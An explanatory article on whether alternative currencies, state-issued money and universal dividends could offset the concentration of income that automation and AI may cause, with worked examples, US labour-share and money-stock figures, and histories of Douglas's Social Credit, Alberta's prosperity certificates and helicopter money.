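# Alternative currencies and universal dividends as responses to economic concentration from automation

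## How automation concentrates income, and how money is made

An alternative currency is money issued by someone other than a state or commercial bank, or by a state on unusual terms, such as in equal shares to every resident. A universal dividend is an equal, regular, unconditional payment to every member of a population. Reformers have proposed both for many reasons, including ending recessions and sharing the value of land. Automation has given them another reason. If machines do most of the work, most income may go to the people who own the machines, and everyone else will need another source of income.

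Some proposals would have the state create money and hand it out. In others, each member of a currency network creates the same number of new units, or an issuer gives tokens to anyone who can prove they are a unique person. Still others leave the monetary system unchanged and give each person shares or a claim on computing power. Judging any of them requires knowing why automation would move income from one group to another and how money is created.

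### From wages to profits

Economists split an economy's total income into the labour share, which is paid as wages, and the rest, which goes to owners of capital, meaning machines, buildings, software and companies. Barr (2026), a governor of the US central bank, the Federal Reserve, uses the same split in the speech *Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards*. He says that labour income is the largest part and that the remainder includes earnings from capital, so who receives it depends on who owns the firms.

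Suppose a firm pays a clerk 6 units of money a year to process invoices, and a machine can do the same job for 5. If the firm replaces the clerk, the machine's owner receives the 5 and the firm keeps the 1 it saved. The clerk and others replaced in the same way look for other work, and the extra applicants hold down pay in the remaining jobs. If this happens across enough jobs, total wages shrink and profits grow, even if every decision is sensible and legal.

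Some of that loss comes back because part of the machine's price pays the wages of the people who build and run it, though they may live in another country. Roytburg (2026), in *‘I don’t think there’s a floor’*, reports that American net imports of the large computers used for AI reached an annual rate of $450 billion, up from roughly $50 billion a year through 2023. The firm may also have to pass its saving on to customers, who then spend more on things that people still make. New technology also tends to create new kinds of jobs.

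How widely the gain from automation spreads depends heavily on competition. If many companies sell equally good machines, the price of using one falls towards the cost of making it, and the gain spreads to everyone who buys from the firms that use them. If only a few companies can make the machines, the owners of those companies keep the gain. Barr takes the second possibility seriously, drawing on work by the economists Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra. AI companies benefit from scale in data and computing power, and they can use their AI to build the next AI faster, so the leaders may pull away from their competitors. Barr calls this a scenario and does not predict that it will happen.

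There is also good evidence that AI can narrow gaps in what workers produce. In one experiment that Barr describes, college-educated professionals wrote short reports and analyses, first alone and then with AI. The AI cut the average time by 40% and raised quality by 18%, and the people who had done worst without it improved the most. The experiment is weaker evidence about pay, because an employer who gets the same reports in 60% of the time might raise wages, ask for more reports, or keep fewer writers.

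In a hypothetical economy, 100 people together produce and sell goods worth 1,000 units of money a year. The money stock is 500 units, so the average unit pays for goods twice a year. Everyone works for the same wage, and ten of the 100 also own all the machines in equal shares. Automation then reduces the labour share of income from 60% to 20%, while output stays the same.

| | Labour share 60% | Labour share 20% |
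|---|---|---|
| Total wages | 600 | 200 |
| Total income from machines | 400 | 800 |
| Income of each of the 90 non-owners | 6 | 2 |
| Income of each of the 10 owners | 46 | 82 |
| Owners' part of all income | 46% | 82% |

Wages fall by 400 a year, or 4 per person. The ten owners each lose 4 in wages but gain 40 in profits, so a net 360 a year moves to them from the other ninety people.

Holding output at 1,000 understates what machines do, since people install them to produce more. Total wages equal the labour share times output. At a 20% share, output would have to triple, to 3,000, before wages got back to 600. If it only doubled, each worker would earn 4 instead of 6. Anyone who expects wages to recover without intervention must therefore expect either very large growth in output or a smaller fall in the labour share. Either is plausible. American output per person has roughly tripled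 since the mid-1960s, but that took about sixty years.

### Who owns the machines

The labour share matters mainly because ownership of the machines is unequal, closer to the split between the ten and the ninety. If everybody owned an equal share of the machines, each person in the small economy would earn 10 a year at any labour share.

By Barr's figures, the top tenth of American households hold 59% of all wealth and the bottom half less than 3%. Shares, the asset that best matches "owning the machines", are even more concentrated. Excluding pensions and retirement accounts, the top tenth own 88% of household stock and mutual fund holdings, the next four tenths 11% and the bottom half 0.6%, according to Federal Reserve figures for the second quarter of 2026 cited in Liverance's *$1 Million in Stocks Puts You Ahead* (2026). Including stock in retirement accounts lowers the top tenth's portion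 to about 82%. The richest 1% alone hold 50.9% of the same class of shares, worth nearly $33 trillion, according to International Business Times' *Wall Street Is Trading Near Record Highs* (2026).

Households between the 50th and 90th percentiles of wealth owned 17.2% of stocks and mutual funds in the third quarter of 1989. Their share rose to 21.2% in 2002, then fell to 11.6% by early 2026, according to the Federal Reserve's *Share of Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares* (2026). Nearly all of that drop came before 2018, so recent AI explains little of it. But it means the next wave of profits will go to a narrower group than the dot-com wave did.

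The smallest of these numbers deserve some caution because the Federal Reserve surveys household balance sheets only every three years. *Distributional Financial Accounts Overview* (2026) describes how its staff interpolate for the quarters between surveys and forecast for the quarters since the latest one. In June 2026 the Federal Reserve put the bottom half's share of stocks at 1.1% for the first quarter, and in September it put the share at 0.6% for the second. Poorer households are unlikely to have lost nearly half their share of the market in three months, so the change probably comes mostly from revised estimates, and the share is about 1% either way.

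Unequal ownership also becomes more unequal over time. As Barr notes, wealth compounds when owners reinvest their returns, so people who already hold rising assets get further ahead of people who live on wages. In the small economy, an owner who receives 82 a year can live very well and still buy most of next year's machines, while a worker who receives 2 buys none.

### Whether AI is already lowering the labour share

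The American labour share is at a record low. For businesses outside farming, it fell from 66.2% at the end of 1960 to 53.7% in the first quarter of 2026 (Phillips, 2026, *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*), then to 52.8% in the second quarter, the lowest since the series began in 1947 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*). On a broader measure, pay and benefits fell to 49.6% of gross domestic income, which is all the income that people and firms earn from producing in the country, in the third quarter, according to a Commerce Department figure cited in Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026). That put 2026 on track to be the only year since 1929 in which workers got less than half.

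The two measures differ by about three points because they are defined differently. Gross domestic income includes government, farms and landlords, and the Commerce Department does not count self-employed people's earnings as employee pay. The Bureau estimates how much of those earnings is pay for work and adds it in. Despite the gap, both measures have been falling.

AI does not appear to have caused most of the fall in labor's share. Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026) puts the share between 60% and 65% from the Second World War until early this century, and Phillips puts it mostly between 54% and 57% since 2010. The big drop therefore came before AI chatbots, and AI can account for a few points at most. The economist Gregory Daco, whom Roytburg interviewed, attributes the productivity gains behind record profits to about a decade of ordinary automation, restrained hiring and capital spending.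 Figures for the second quarter of 2026 are consistent with his explanation. Output grew 1.7% on 0.3% more hours, pay after inflation was flat or slightly down, and profit margins reached a record 14.9% of GDP.

In July, Barr found little evidence of displacement across the whole economy, but some evidence that young people in certain occupations were finding it harder to get a first job. By November, Barr was a little more worried and saw signs that AI was replacing labour in some sectors, but still described "relatively little displacement" so far and even some added jobs.

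Neither Barr nor Daco blames AI for the fall so far, but they are much less sure about what comes next. Daco sees nothing to stop the share from falling below 50% if gains keep going to a few firms. Daco also recalls that in the 1990s a few firms made the early profits before cheaper software spread through the economy and wages rose. The gains from AI could spread in the same way, or they could stay with the companies that can afford the data centres.

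Between the end of 1960 and mid-2026 the labour share fell 13.4 points, or about two points a decade. At that pace it would reach the small economy's 20% in about 160 years. The argument that automation makes a dividend urgent therefore depends on AI speeding up the decline. People can also argue for a dividend, whatever AI does, because the top tenth already own 88% of the shares.

### Where money comes from

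Several of the proposals would change who creates money. At present, most money consists of balances in bank accounts, and commercial banks create those balances when they lend.

Suppose a baker in the small economy borrows 50 for an oven. The bank adds 50 to the baker's account and records that the baker owes it 50. It does not take the money from another customer's savings, so the money supply grows by 50. The baker pays the oven-maker, who banks elsewhere, and the baker's bank settles with the oven-maker's bank in reserves, which are balances that banks keep at the central bank. When the baker repays the loan, the bank cancels both the debt and the matching balance, and that money stops existing.

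A bank cannot do this without limit. It needs borrowers who look likely to repay, enough capital to absorb losses on those who don't, and reserves to settle payments. American banks have faced no reserve requirement since March 2020, so their lending is not capped at a fixed multiple of reserves, as older textbooks described. The central bank steers lending mainly through interest rates. It creates reserves by adding them to banks' accounts, either as loans or in exchange for government bonds, and it gives banks paper notes in exchange for reserves when they want them. If it buys a bond from a pension fund, the fund's bank gains reserves and the fund gains a bank balance, so the supply of ordinary money grows too.

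Critics of this system object that new money is created as somebody's debt, and they correctly point out that it reaches creditworthy borrowers and bond sellers first. But borrowers must repay the money with interest, so a loan benefits them much less than a gift of the same size.

Seigniorage is the purchasing power an issuer gains by creating money that costs less to make than it can buy. A $100 note, for example, costs a few cents to print. Central banks mostly collect this gain slowly, as interest. Suppose 50 of the small economy's 500 in money is paper notes, and the central bank holds 50 of government bonds against them that pay 4% a year. It earns 2 a year and, after its costs, passes the profit to the treasury. The public therefore benefits through the government's budget rather than through direct payments. These transfers can stop. From late 2022, the Federal Reserve was paying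 more interest on reserves than it earned on its bonds, and it stopped its regular payments to the US Treasury.

Commercial banks get something similar, though economists disagree about whether to call it seigniorage. If the other 450 is bank deposits matched by loans, and banks charge 5% on the loans and pay 2% on the deposits, they earn 13.5 a year before paying staff and covering bad loans. Competition between banks returns some of this to customers through better rates. People who want to move money creation to the public usually have both this 13.5 and the central bank's 2 in mind.

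The equation that ties money to prices is short:

M × V = P × Y

M is the money stock, and V is velocity, the number of times a year an average unit of money is spent on newly produced goods and services. P is the average price level, and Y is the quantity of goods and services the economy produces in a year. In the small economy, with the price of one unit of goods set at 1, MV = PY becomes 500 × 2 = 1 × 1,000.

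The equation is true by definition, because V is whatever number makes the two sides match. It becomes a theory once someone assumes that one of the variables stays constant. If M rises from 500 to 600 while velocity and output stay the same, prices must rise by a fifth. If output also grows by a fifth, to 1,200, prices need not change. If output stays the same but people hold on to the extra money, V falls to about 1.67 and prices don't change either. Most disagreements about paying people in new money are about which of these three things will happen.

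The equation does not include the labour share. The small economy satisfies it with a labour share of either 60% or 20%, so a central bank could keep prices steady while ninety people lost two thirds of their income. Concentration can still affect the equation indirectly, through velocity, because rich households spend a smaller part of what they receive. If the ten owners let money accumulate and velocity fell from 2 to 1.8, total spending would fall to 900, and either prices or output would have to drop by a tenth. Advocates of new currencies often have this case in mind when they argue that sharing out money would help production as well as the poor.

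### Income without wages

A person without a wage can be paid from other people's income, assets, or newly created money. Any of these could in principle replace the wage.

With taxes and transfers, the state takes half of the owners' 800 in profits and pays each person 4. This brings non-owners back to 6. Each owner ends up with 46, made up of 2 in wages, 40 in after-tax profits and the payment of 4. This restores the original distribution exactly, provided the owners stay, keep investing and report their profits. Recipients also depend on the legislature, which can end the payment with another vote.

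If a public fund owns half of the machines, it collects 400 a year and pays each person 4. The yearly result is identical. The hard part is that the fund must first acquire the machines, and their present owners will want to be paid.

With new money, an issuer credits each person with 4 units a year, without taxing anyone or requiring anyone to sell a machine. But the 400 units issued each year equal four fifths of the entire money stock, and prices limit how much people could buy with them. When prices rise, everyone who already held money loses some purchasing power, so part of the payment is a transfer from savers.

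Most of the well-known proposals lean on one of the three.

| Proposal | What each person receives | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Universal basic income | Regular cash, usually enough for basic needs | Taxes and transfers |
| Public wealth fund dividend | Cash from a state-owned portfolio of shares and other assets | Ownership |
| Universal basic capital | Income-earning assets of their own, such as shares | Ownership |
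| Universal basic compute | A claim on computing power or AI usage, to use, sell or give away | Ownership |
| State dividend in new money | Money the state creates for the purpose | New money |
| Libre currency | An equal share of every new unit, as a member of the currency | New money |
| Tokens for verified humans | Newly issued tokens, after proving that they have only one account | New money |
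| Currency with demurrage, a charge that steadily reduces what a holder has | Nothing, unless the issuer pays out the charge | Transfers from people who hold money |

A universal basic income and a universal dividend differ in how the amount is set, though people often use the terms interchangeably. A universal basic income is a regular, unconditional cash payment to every individual, usually paid from taxes and set to cover basic needs. A universal dividend gives every member an equal share of whatever a common source yields. If basic needs in the small economy cost 5 a year per person, a basic income would require 500 every year, whether the year was good or bad. A fund that owned a tenth of the machines would collect 80 and pay each person a universal dividend of 0.8, which is too little to live on.

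## How much income newly created money can pay

In the small economy of 100 people, automation cut wages by 400 a year, and the money stock is 500. An issuer can create as many units as it likes, but how much they buy depends on how much money people are willing to hold and how fast it loses value.

### The share of spending that new money covers

Take a currency in which every member creates the same number of new units each year. Let r be the part of its value that existing money loses in a year, either because the issuer removes 7% of every balance or because prices rise. Let g be the yearly growth in the number of members, M the money stock and V velocity. At the end of a year, the stock consists of what remains of last year's money plus the new units:

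M(this year) = (1 − r) × M(last year) + new units

Members spend the average unit V times, so their spending over the year is V × M(this year). Dividing the new units by that spending gives the share of an average member's spending that the new units cover:

share = [1 − (1 − r) × M(last year) / M(this year)] / V

If membership grows by g a year, the number of new units does too, and after enough years the whole stock grows at the same rate. M(last year) / M(this year) is then 1 / (1 + g), and the expression simplifies to:

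share = (r + g) / (V × (1 + g))

With r at 7%, g at 2% and V at 1, the share is 0.09 / 1.02, or about 9%.

The result does not depend on how many units each member creates. If everyone created twice as many, the money stock and prices would both double, and the new units would cover the same 9%. To pay more, an issuer has to make old money lose value faster, recruit members faster, or persuade people to hold more money relative to what they spend, which lowers its velocity, V. At a velocity of 1, the average person holds a year's spending in money, and at 2, half a year's. AI agents that kept their owners' cash balances close to zero would raise V and reduce the payment.

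In *Circles*, Köppelmann, Boes and Ernst describe a currency of that name whose members each create one unit an hour while every balance shrinks by 7% a year. They once presented Circles as a form of basic income, so they have reason to want it to cover a large share of spending. They now estimate that new units will cover around 9% of an average user's spending in the long run, and they concede that people expect a basic income to cover 25–30% or more.

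The derivation assumes that Circles is the only money in use, that velocity stays constant and that every active member collects all the units they are due. The first assumption matters most for a young currency. If members do a tenth of their spending in Circles, new units cover 0.9% of what they spend overall.

The share is higher at the start, when there is little old money. With the same three values, the full version of the formula gives 100% in the first year, 24% in the fifth, 15% in the tenth and 9.4% in the thirtieth. Rapid recruitment also raises the share, which would be 38% if membership grew by 50% a year. That can make a new currency look far more generous than it will be once most of the people who want to join have joined.

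In principle, a loss of value has the same effect whether it comes from a fee or from inflation. Köppelmann and colleagues show that a currency with no fee and a yearly rise in each member's allowance gives everybody the same share of the money supply as one with a 7% fee. The allowance has to rise by about 7.5% a year, because 1 / 0.93 is about 1.075. The formula therefore applies both to a state that prints dollars and to a network that charges its members for holding tokens.

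### The small economy and the United States

The small economy has a velocity of 2 and a constant population, so at r = 7% new money covers 3.5% of spending. That is 35 a year, or 0.35 per person, compared with a lost wage of 4.

Non-owners gain less than the 0.35 they receive, because they also lose on the money they hold. Suppose everyone holds money equal to half a year's income. A non-owner with an income of 2 a year holds 1, loses 0.07 and receives 0.35, for a net gain of 0.28. An owner with an income of 82 holds 41, loses 2.87 and receives 0.35, for a net loss of 2.52. The transfer runs from rich to poor, but it raises a non-owner's income only from 2 to 2.28, compared with 6 before automation.

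The owners keep most of their wealth in machines, and a charge on money does not apply to those. If the machines sell for ten times their yearly income, they are worth 8,000, sixteen times the money stock, and a levy of less than half a percent on them would raise the same 35. Zhang, Basescu and Ford (2020) acknowledge this weakness in their own design in *Economic Principles of PoPCoin, a Democratic Time-based Cryptocurrency*. PoPCoin regularly shares out a fixed fraction of the money stock equally among its participants. The resulting charge falls on money but not on real estate or investments. They expect this to make those assets more attractive, which limits both the value PoPCoin can reach and what it can do about inequality.

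How much income new money can pay in a real economy depends heavily on what counts as money. Base money is notes and coins plus bank reserves. M2, a common measure of broad money, is notes and coins plus most of what the public keeps in bank accounts and retail money market funds. The table uses figures for both measures from the Federal Reserve's *Money Stock Measures* for October 2026 and assumes an economy of about $33 trillion a year and 343 million residents.

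| | Base money | M2 |
|---|---|---|
| Stock | $5.46 trillion | $23.53 trillion |
| Velocity | 6.0 | 1.4 |
| 7% of the stock | $382 billion | $1,647 billion |
| As a share of GDP | 1.2% | 5.0% |
| Per resident, per year | $1,100 | $4,800 |
| Actual growth over the past year | $98 billion (1.8%) | $1,310 billion (5.9%) |

Paying every resident $1,000 a month would cost about $4.1 trillion a year. New money equal to 7% of base money would cover 9% of that, and new money equal to 7% of M2 would cover 40%.

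The M2 figure is large enough to matter, but commercial banks create most of M2 by making loans. If the government gave away another $1.6 trillion while banks went on lending as before, M2 would grow by about 13% a year instead of 6%. A government that doesn't restrict bank lending is therefore limited to roughly the amount in the base money column. Even that amount is an overestimate, because reserves make up more than half of base money and the Federal Reserve pays interest on them.

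### Issuing money faster

To replace all 400 of the lost wages in the small economy, the issuer would have to raise r until money lost 80% of its value every year. Without a holding fee, prices would have to rise fivefold each year. The calculation also assumes that people would still keep half a year's income in this money, but they would keep less.

In 1956 the economist Phillip Cagan worked out how an issuer's revenue changes when people respond to inflation by holding less money. The issuer's real revenue is the rate of money growth multiplied by the purchasing power people hold as money. Cagan assumed that each extra point of inflation cuts those holdings by the same percentage. As money growth increases, revenue therefore rises at first, then falls once holdings shrink proportionally faster than the rate rises.

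Suppose that in the small economy each extra percentage point of money growth cuts money holdings by about 1%. Holdings and revenue are in today's prices. Growth rates compound continuously, so at 100% growth the money stock multiplies by about 2.7 in a year.

| Money growth per year | Money people hold | What the new money buys |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 466 | 33 |
| 50% | 303 | 152 |
| 100% | 184 | 184 |
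| 200% | 68 | 135 |
| 400% | 9 | 37 |

Revenue peaks at 184, less than half of what the workers lost. At 400% the issuer collects barely more than it did at 7%, and the currency is nearly useless. The maximum revenue depends on the 1% assumption, so the amounts governments have collected this way are a useful check.

*Seigniorage and Inflation* (Kiguel and Neumeyer, 1995) estimates the inflation rate at which Argentina's government could have raised the most revenue by creating money between 1979 and 1989. That rate was about 20% a month in some periods and about 30% a month in another, and the most the government could raise in the long run was a little over 6% of GDP. Inflation of 20% a month multiplies prices by about nine in a year, which is too harmful to justify raising 6% of GDP.

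For a while, Venezuela raised more from money creation, which brought in 11.4% of GDP at its peak in 2017 and paid for 28.5% of public spending, according to *The end of Venezuela’s hyperinflation* (2022). But the currency lost so much value that Venezuelans had a strong reason to hold and use as little of it as possible, which undermined the revenue.

Few studies put the revenue-maximizing inflation rate above 15% a month, yet hyperinflations run at over 50%. The usual explanation for why governments go past the peak, which BSI Economics' *The dynamics of hyperinflation* sets out, is that people need time to cut their cash balances, so a government that prints money faster collects extra revenue until they catch up. A dividend paid this way would look affordable in its first months and then shrink.

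*The Monetary Dynamics of Hyperinflation Reconsidered*, by Benati, seriously challenges Cagan's peak. Benati examined 20 hyperinflations, from the French Revolution to Venezuela, and found that faster money growth almost always brought in more revenue. In two cases revenue levelled off near the end, but it showed no sign of falling as Cagan predicted. Benati argues that economists kept finding a peak because the equation they used always has one, whatever the data. An equation in which holdings fall by a fixed percentage each time inflation doubles has no peak and fits these episodes better. Benati also estimates that Weimar Germany was collecting nearly a quarter of output through money creation at the height of its hyperinflation.

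Even if Cagan was wrong about the peak, replacing the lost wages with new money requires hyperinflation, because revenue rises far more slowly than money growth. Benati's estimates are close to a square-root rule, under which doubling the revenue takes four times the money growth. In the small economy, raising revenue from 35 to 400 multiplies it by 11.4, so money growth would have to rise about 131 times, from 7% to over 900% a year. Prices would then double roughly every four weeks.

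In Benati's account, a shock can also turn very high inflation into runaway inflation. Weimar Germany's inflation was very high but fairly steady until the end of 1922. After France occupied the Ruhr in January 1923, the budget deficit soared and inflation accelerated sharply. A government that relied on new money for its citizens' incomes would have trouble cutting back in a crisis, when people would need the payment most.

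### Taking money creation away from banks

The other way to raise the payment is to have the state, rather than banks, create the money counted in the M2 column. In the 1930s a group of American economists, among them Henry Simons of the University of Chicago and Irving Fisher of Yale, proposed this in what became known as the Chicago Plan. Banks would have to back every deposit in full with money issued by the government. They could still lend, but only out of retained earnings or borrowed money, so a loan would no longer create a deposit.

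Benes and Kumhof (2012) tested the plan in a model of the American economy in *The Chicago Plan Revisited*, an IMF working paper that does not represent the fund's views. They found large benefits, including an end to bank runs and output almost 10% higher in the long run. The model contains two gains that could fund a dividend, a very large one that happens once and a much smaller one that recurs every year.

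The one-off gain comes from the switch. Banks in the model owe depositors 184% of GDP and hold no government money against it, so they borrow that amount from the treasury. Benes and Kumhof have the government use most of its resulting claim on the banks to cancel debts, including bank-held government bonds worth 20% of GDP and household loans worth 80%. At 2026 output, 80% of GDP is about $77,000 per resident.

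The government would put this money in restricted accounts that people could use only to repay bank loans, so the plan would not add to the money people hold and should not push up prices. Benes and Kumhof suggest giving each person an equal amount, to avoid penalising people who had stayed out of debt. Any balance left after repaying loans would become a stake in an investment trust. This is closer to universal basic capital than to a dividend, and the government could do it only once.

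In the small economy, the same switch would give the state a claim of 450 on the banks, slightly more than the 400 in wages that workers lose in one year. In the second year, the workers would be short by 400 again.

The yearly gain comes from the model's 2% economic growth, which lets the money stock grow at the same rate while prices stay stable. Two percent of a stock worth about 180% of GDP is 3.6% of GDP, which in 2026 would be about $1.2 trillion, or $3,500 per resident. In Benes and Kumhof's model, this money pays for tax cuts, which account for part of the 10% output gain. Paying it out as a dividend instead would give up some of that gain.

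The $3,500 figure may also be too high. The government in the model lends to banks at a subsidised rate, which costs 1.3% of GDP a year. The 184% includes deposit-like liabilities of firms outside the ordinary banking system. M2 is now about 71% of GDP, and 2% growth on that base is 1.4% of GDP, or roughly $1,400 per resident. To reach the larger figure, regulators would have to bring those outside firms into the plan and stop others from inventing new substitutes for money. Benes and Kumhof acknowledge that private debt instruments could become near-money without strict regulation.

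The two approaches do not combine well. Benes and Kumhof calculate that even mild inflation would reduce the yearly gain under the Chicago Plan, because the people who hold the most money in their model quickly reduce their holdings when holding money costs more.

### Money for a faster-growing economy

If velocity is constant, the money stock can grow as fast as output without raising prices (MV = PY), and automation could make output grow much faster. The table shows how much new money could be created in the first year at stable prices for three rates of output growth, with the whole increase distributed in equal payments. The American columns use October's base money and M2, and the M2 column again assumes that banks stop creating money.

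| Growth in output | Small economy, new money | As a share of output | US base money, per resident | US M2, per resident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 15 | 1.5% | $480 | $2,100 |
| 10% | 50 | 4.5% | $1,600 | $6,900 |
| 30% | 150 | 11.5% | $4,800 | $20,600 |

Some advocates of large state dividends argue that AI will produce so much that the payments cannot cause inflation. They have a point at 30% growth, which could support an American dividend of $20,600 a year, more than most proposals for a basic income. But the economy would have to double in under three years, and the extra output would have to be things people want to buy. If machines produced much more software while the number of homes stayed the same, recipients would bid up rents.

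Growth is currently far below that. The American economy grew at an annual rate of 2.2% in the second quarter of 2026 and 4.3% in the third, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026), so the 3% row is the relevant one for now.

Money holders pay for this dividend too, though they may not notice. If output grew by 10% and nobody issued new money, prices would fall by about 9%, and every existing unit would buy more. Issuing new money to keep prices steady takes that gain from existing holders and shares it out equally. In a currency with a fixed allowance per member, like Circles, prices instead fall when output per person rises. The new units still cover around 9% of spending, but that share buys more.

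Growth fast enough to pay a good dividend would also raise wages. In the small economy a non-owner earns 2, and if the labour share stays at 20%, that wage grows with output. At 3% growth, wages alone take 38 years to get back to 6, and adding the new money shortens this to 35. At 10% growth, the new money shortens the wait from 12 years to 10, and at 30%, from 5 years to 3. In each case wage growth produces most of the recovery, and the new money brings it forward by two or three years.

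It does much less to reduce concentration. In the third year of 30% growth, a non-owner's income is 6.9, including the dividend, and an owner's is 183. The owner's income is 26 times the non-owner's, compared with less than 8 times before automation and 41 times just after it.

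## Dividends issued by the state

A national dividend is an equal payment to every resident, funded by money the state creates. Taxes or borrowing could fund the same payment, but taxes leave people with less to spend, and the state has to repay loans with interest. Creating money avoids both problems, but if prices rise as a result, the money people already hold buys less.

### Douglas and the A + B theorem

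The idea owes most to Clifford Hugh Douglas, a British engineer. While sorting out the accounts of a government aircraft factory during the First World War, he noticed that each week the factory added more to the cost of its products than it paid out in wages and salaries. His *Credit-Power and Democracy* (1920) generalised this into the A + B theorem, in which A is everything a firm pays to individuals (wages, salaries and dividends) and B is everything it pays to other organisations, such as for materials and bank charges. Douglas argued that a firm must charge at least A + B to survive, but the public has only A to spend, so it can never buy everything that industry makes.

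An obvious objection is that one firm's B payments become another firm's wages. In *Social Credit*, Douglas (1924) answers with an argument about timing and bank credit. A mill pays its weavers months before the shirts reach the shop, and they have spent the money by then. If the mill paid for the cloth with a bank loan, it repays the loan when it sells the cloth. The repayment destroys that money, but the price of the shirt still includes the cost of the cloth.

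Since industry does sell most of what it makes, something must fill the gap. Douglas thought it was exports and, above all, new bank loans for factories and machines, because the people who build them spend their wages on goods already in the shops. But those loans add costs that later prices have to recover, so industry goes further into debt to the banks. Lending more to producers can't fix this, because the new money has to reach consumers without becoming a cost to any firm.

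Douglas justified giving the dividend to everyone with a separate argument, the "cultural heritage". Earlier economists traced wealth to land, labour and capital. Douglas added the accumulated knowledge of how to make things, which increases what the other three can produce. He argued that many people, most of them now dead, built up this knowledge, so the community inherits it and is the chief rightful owner of modern industry. By this reasoning, unemployment is a sign of progress, provided people still get an income.

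An appendix to *Social Credit* applies Douglas's proposals to Scotland. The government would value everything in the country, including the people, and pay out 1% of the total each year through the post office. Douglas expected each family to receive more than £300 a year, about double a manual worker's wage. For a family of four, that implies capital of more than £7,500 a person. Scotland's land, railways and buildings were worth far less than that, so most of the total had to be the value Douglas put on the people. Shoppers would also get back 25% of what they spent at registered firms.

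The Scottish dividend was conditional. For the first five years, people who refused work in their usual trade could lose it, and the scheme excluded anyone whose other income was more than four times the dividend. Douglas's *Social Credit* blames a ring of financiers for the shortage of money and calls the conventional ideas of reward and value "Semitic", and his later writings were openly antisemitic.

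### What survives of the theorem

Douglas defended the theorem in public debates with three prominent economists in the 1930s. Bridger's *A B and All That* collects these debates from a supporter's point of view. The standard refutation can be illustrated with a baker and a miller. The baker buys flour for 40 a week, pays 60 in wages and profit, and sells the bread for 100. The baker's A is 60, so customers appear to be 40 short. But while the baker uses this week's flour, the miller is grinding next week's and paying out 40 in wages and profit. Total income for the week is 100, enough to buy the bread. The theorem wrongly compares one firm's payments to individuals with a price that covers the costs of several firms.

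Douglas's point about timing matters when production changes. If the miller expects poor sales and grinds half as much flour, incomes fall to 80 and bread worth 20 goes unsold, so the gap can open in a slump. If the miller expands in a boom, the gap reverses. Incomes exceed 100 and the price of bread rises.

John Maynard Keynes, in *The General Theory* (1936), thought the theorem contained a good deal of mystification but credited Douglas with seeing a real problem. Firms include the wear on their machines in their prices, and if they don't spend that money on replacements, it drops out of circulation. The same happens when people save and nobody invests the savings. Unlike Keynes, Douglas insisted that the gap exists whether or not people save.

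Falling wages do not make Douglas's argument correct, because his A includes dividends as well as wages. With a labour share of 20%, the small economy pays out 200 in wages and 800 in profits, which together still equal the price of its output. A shortfall occurs only if the owners leave some of the 800 unspent. If they left 100 a year in the bank, the state could create 100 a year and pay each person 1 without raising prices, which would lift a non-owner's income from 2 to 3. But after five years the owners would hold 500 of unspent money, as much as the original money stock. If they then spent it on houses or land, the state would have to tax it back or accept a jump in prices.

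The heritage argument does not depend on the theorem, and it has gained new supporters because of AI. In Resilience's *Most of the world's wealth belongs to all of us* (2026), the writer Jeremy Lent argues that AI companies have enclosed the accumulated writing of humanity and owe everyone a share. Lent would collect that share through taxes on wealth and land, so the argument supports a dividend but doesn't determine how to fund it. The argument also fits poorly with national borders. The discoveries behind a Scottish factory came from all over the world, yet Douglas limited the dividend to people born in Scotland.

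### Alberta

In August 1935, voters in the Canadian province of Alberta gave a Social Credit party 56 of the 63 seats in the legislature. Its leader, William Aberhart, had promised every adult $25 a month. Paying roughly 400,000 adults would have cost about $120 million a year, several times the province's revenue. Alberta was already short of cash and defaulted on a bond in April 1936.

That August the government issued "prosperity certificates" with a face value of $1. Holders had to stick a one-cent stamp on each certificate every week to keep it valid, an idea from the economist Silvio Gesell, not Douglas. After 104 weeks the stamps would have raised $1.04, enough for the province to redeem the certificate for $1. Banks and many shops refused the certificates, and most holders cashed them in as soon as the province let them. The government gave up on them in 1937.

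The certificates are weak evidence about national dividends because the province paid them as wages to relief workers building roads, and it issued only about $250,000 worth, or some 30 cents per resident.

Aberhart had asked for eighteen months to deliver the dividend. When they ran out, his party's backbenchers rebelled, and the government passed laws to license banks and put their lending under provincial boards. Canada's constitution gives the federal parliament authority over banking and currency, and the federal government disallowed the laws within weeks. In October 1937 the legislature tried again, adding a tax on banks and a bill that would have forced newspapers to print government statements. The lieutenant governor withheld assent, and in 1938 the Supreme Court of Canada ruled against all three bills.

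Albertans never received the promised $25 a month. In 1957 a later Social Credit government sent adults about $20 each, but the money came from oil royalties. Alberta therefore never tested whether a state can fund a dividend with new money, though its experience showed that a government needs power over banks and currency to try.

### Helicopter money and "QE for people"

In 1969 the American economist Milton Friedman gave the best-known illustration of a state handing out new money. In it, a helicopter drops banknotes on a community, and everyone believes this will never happen again. People now have more cash than they want to hold, so they spend it. But whatever one person spends another receives, so the community as a whole still holds all the cash, and prices rise until the larger stock of money buys only what the old one did.

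In Friedman's simplest case, each person picks up as much cash as they already had, and nobody gains. But equal amounts per person redistribute wealth. If the helicopter drops 5 units for each person in the automated small economy, the money stock doubles, and prices eventually double too. A non-owner who held 1 now has 6, worth 3 at the old prices, a gain of a year's income. An owner who held 41 has 46, worth 23, a loss of 18. This works well once, but people who expect another drop every year will hold less money.

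Friedman's helicopter later became a proposal for fighting slumps, when idle workers and factories can meet extra spending without raising prices much. In a 2002 speech quoted in Fortune (2025), Ben Bernanke, later chair of the Federal Reserve, pointed out that a government able to create dollars at almost no cost can always push prices up. After the 2008 financial crisis, central banks did create money on a huge scale, but they used it to buy bonds, a policy called quantitative easing (QE). That raised bond and share prices, so people who owned bonds and shares gained most directly.

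Campaigners for "QE for people" proposed that central banks give the money they create to everyone instead of buying bonds with it. In 2015, when the European Central Bank was buying €60 billion of bonds a month, 19 economists wrote to the *Financial Times* that the same money could give every eurozone citizen €175 a month for 19 months. The bank did not adopt the proposal and kept buying bonds.

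Helicopter money has a continuing cost if the central bank pays interest on reserves, as most do. When the state credits people's accounts, their banks gain the same amount of reserves. At 4% interest, a dividend of $1,000 costs the central bank $40 a year, about as much as if the government had taken out a short-term loan. Claudio Borio and colleagues at the Bank for International Settlements, a bank for central banks, made this objection in 2016. The state can avoid the cost by paying no interest on the extra reserves, but that works as a tax on banks, which will pass some of it on to depositors.

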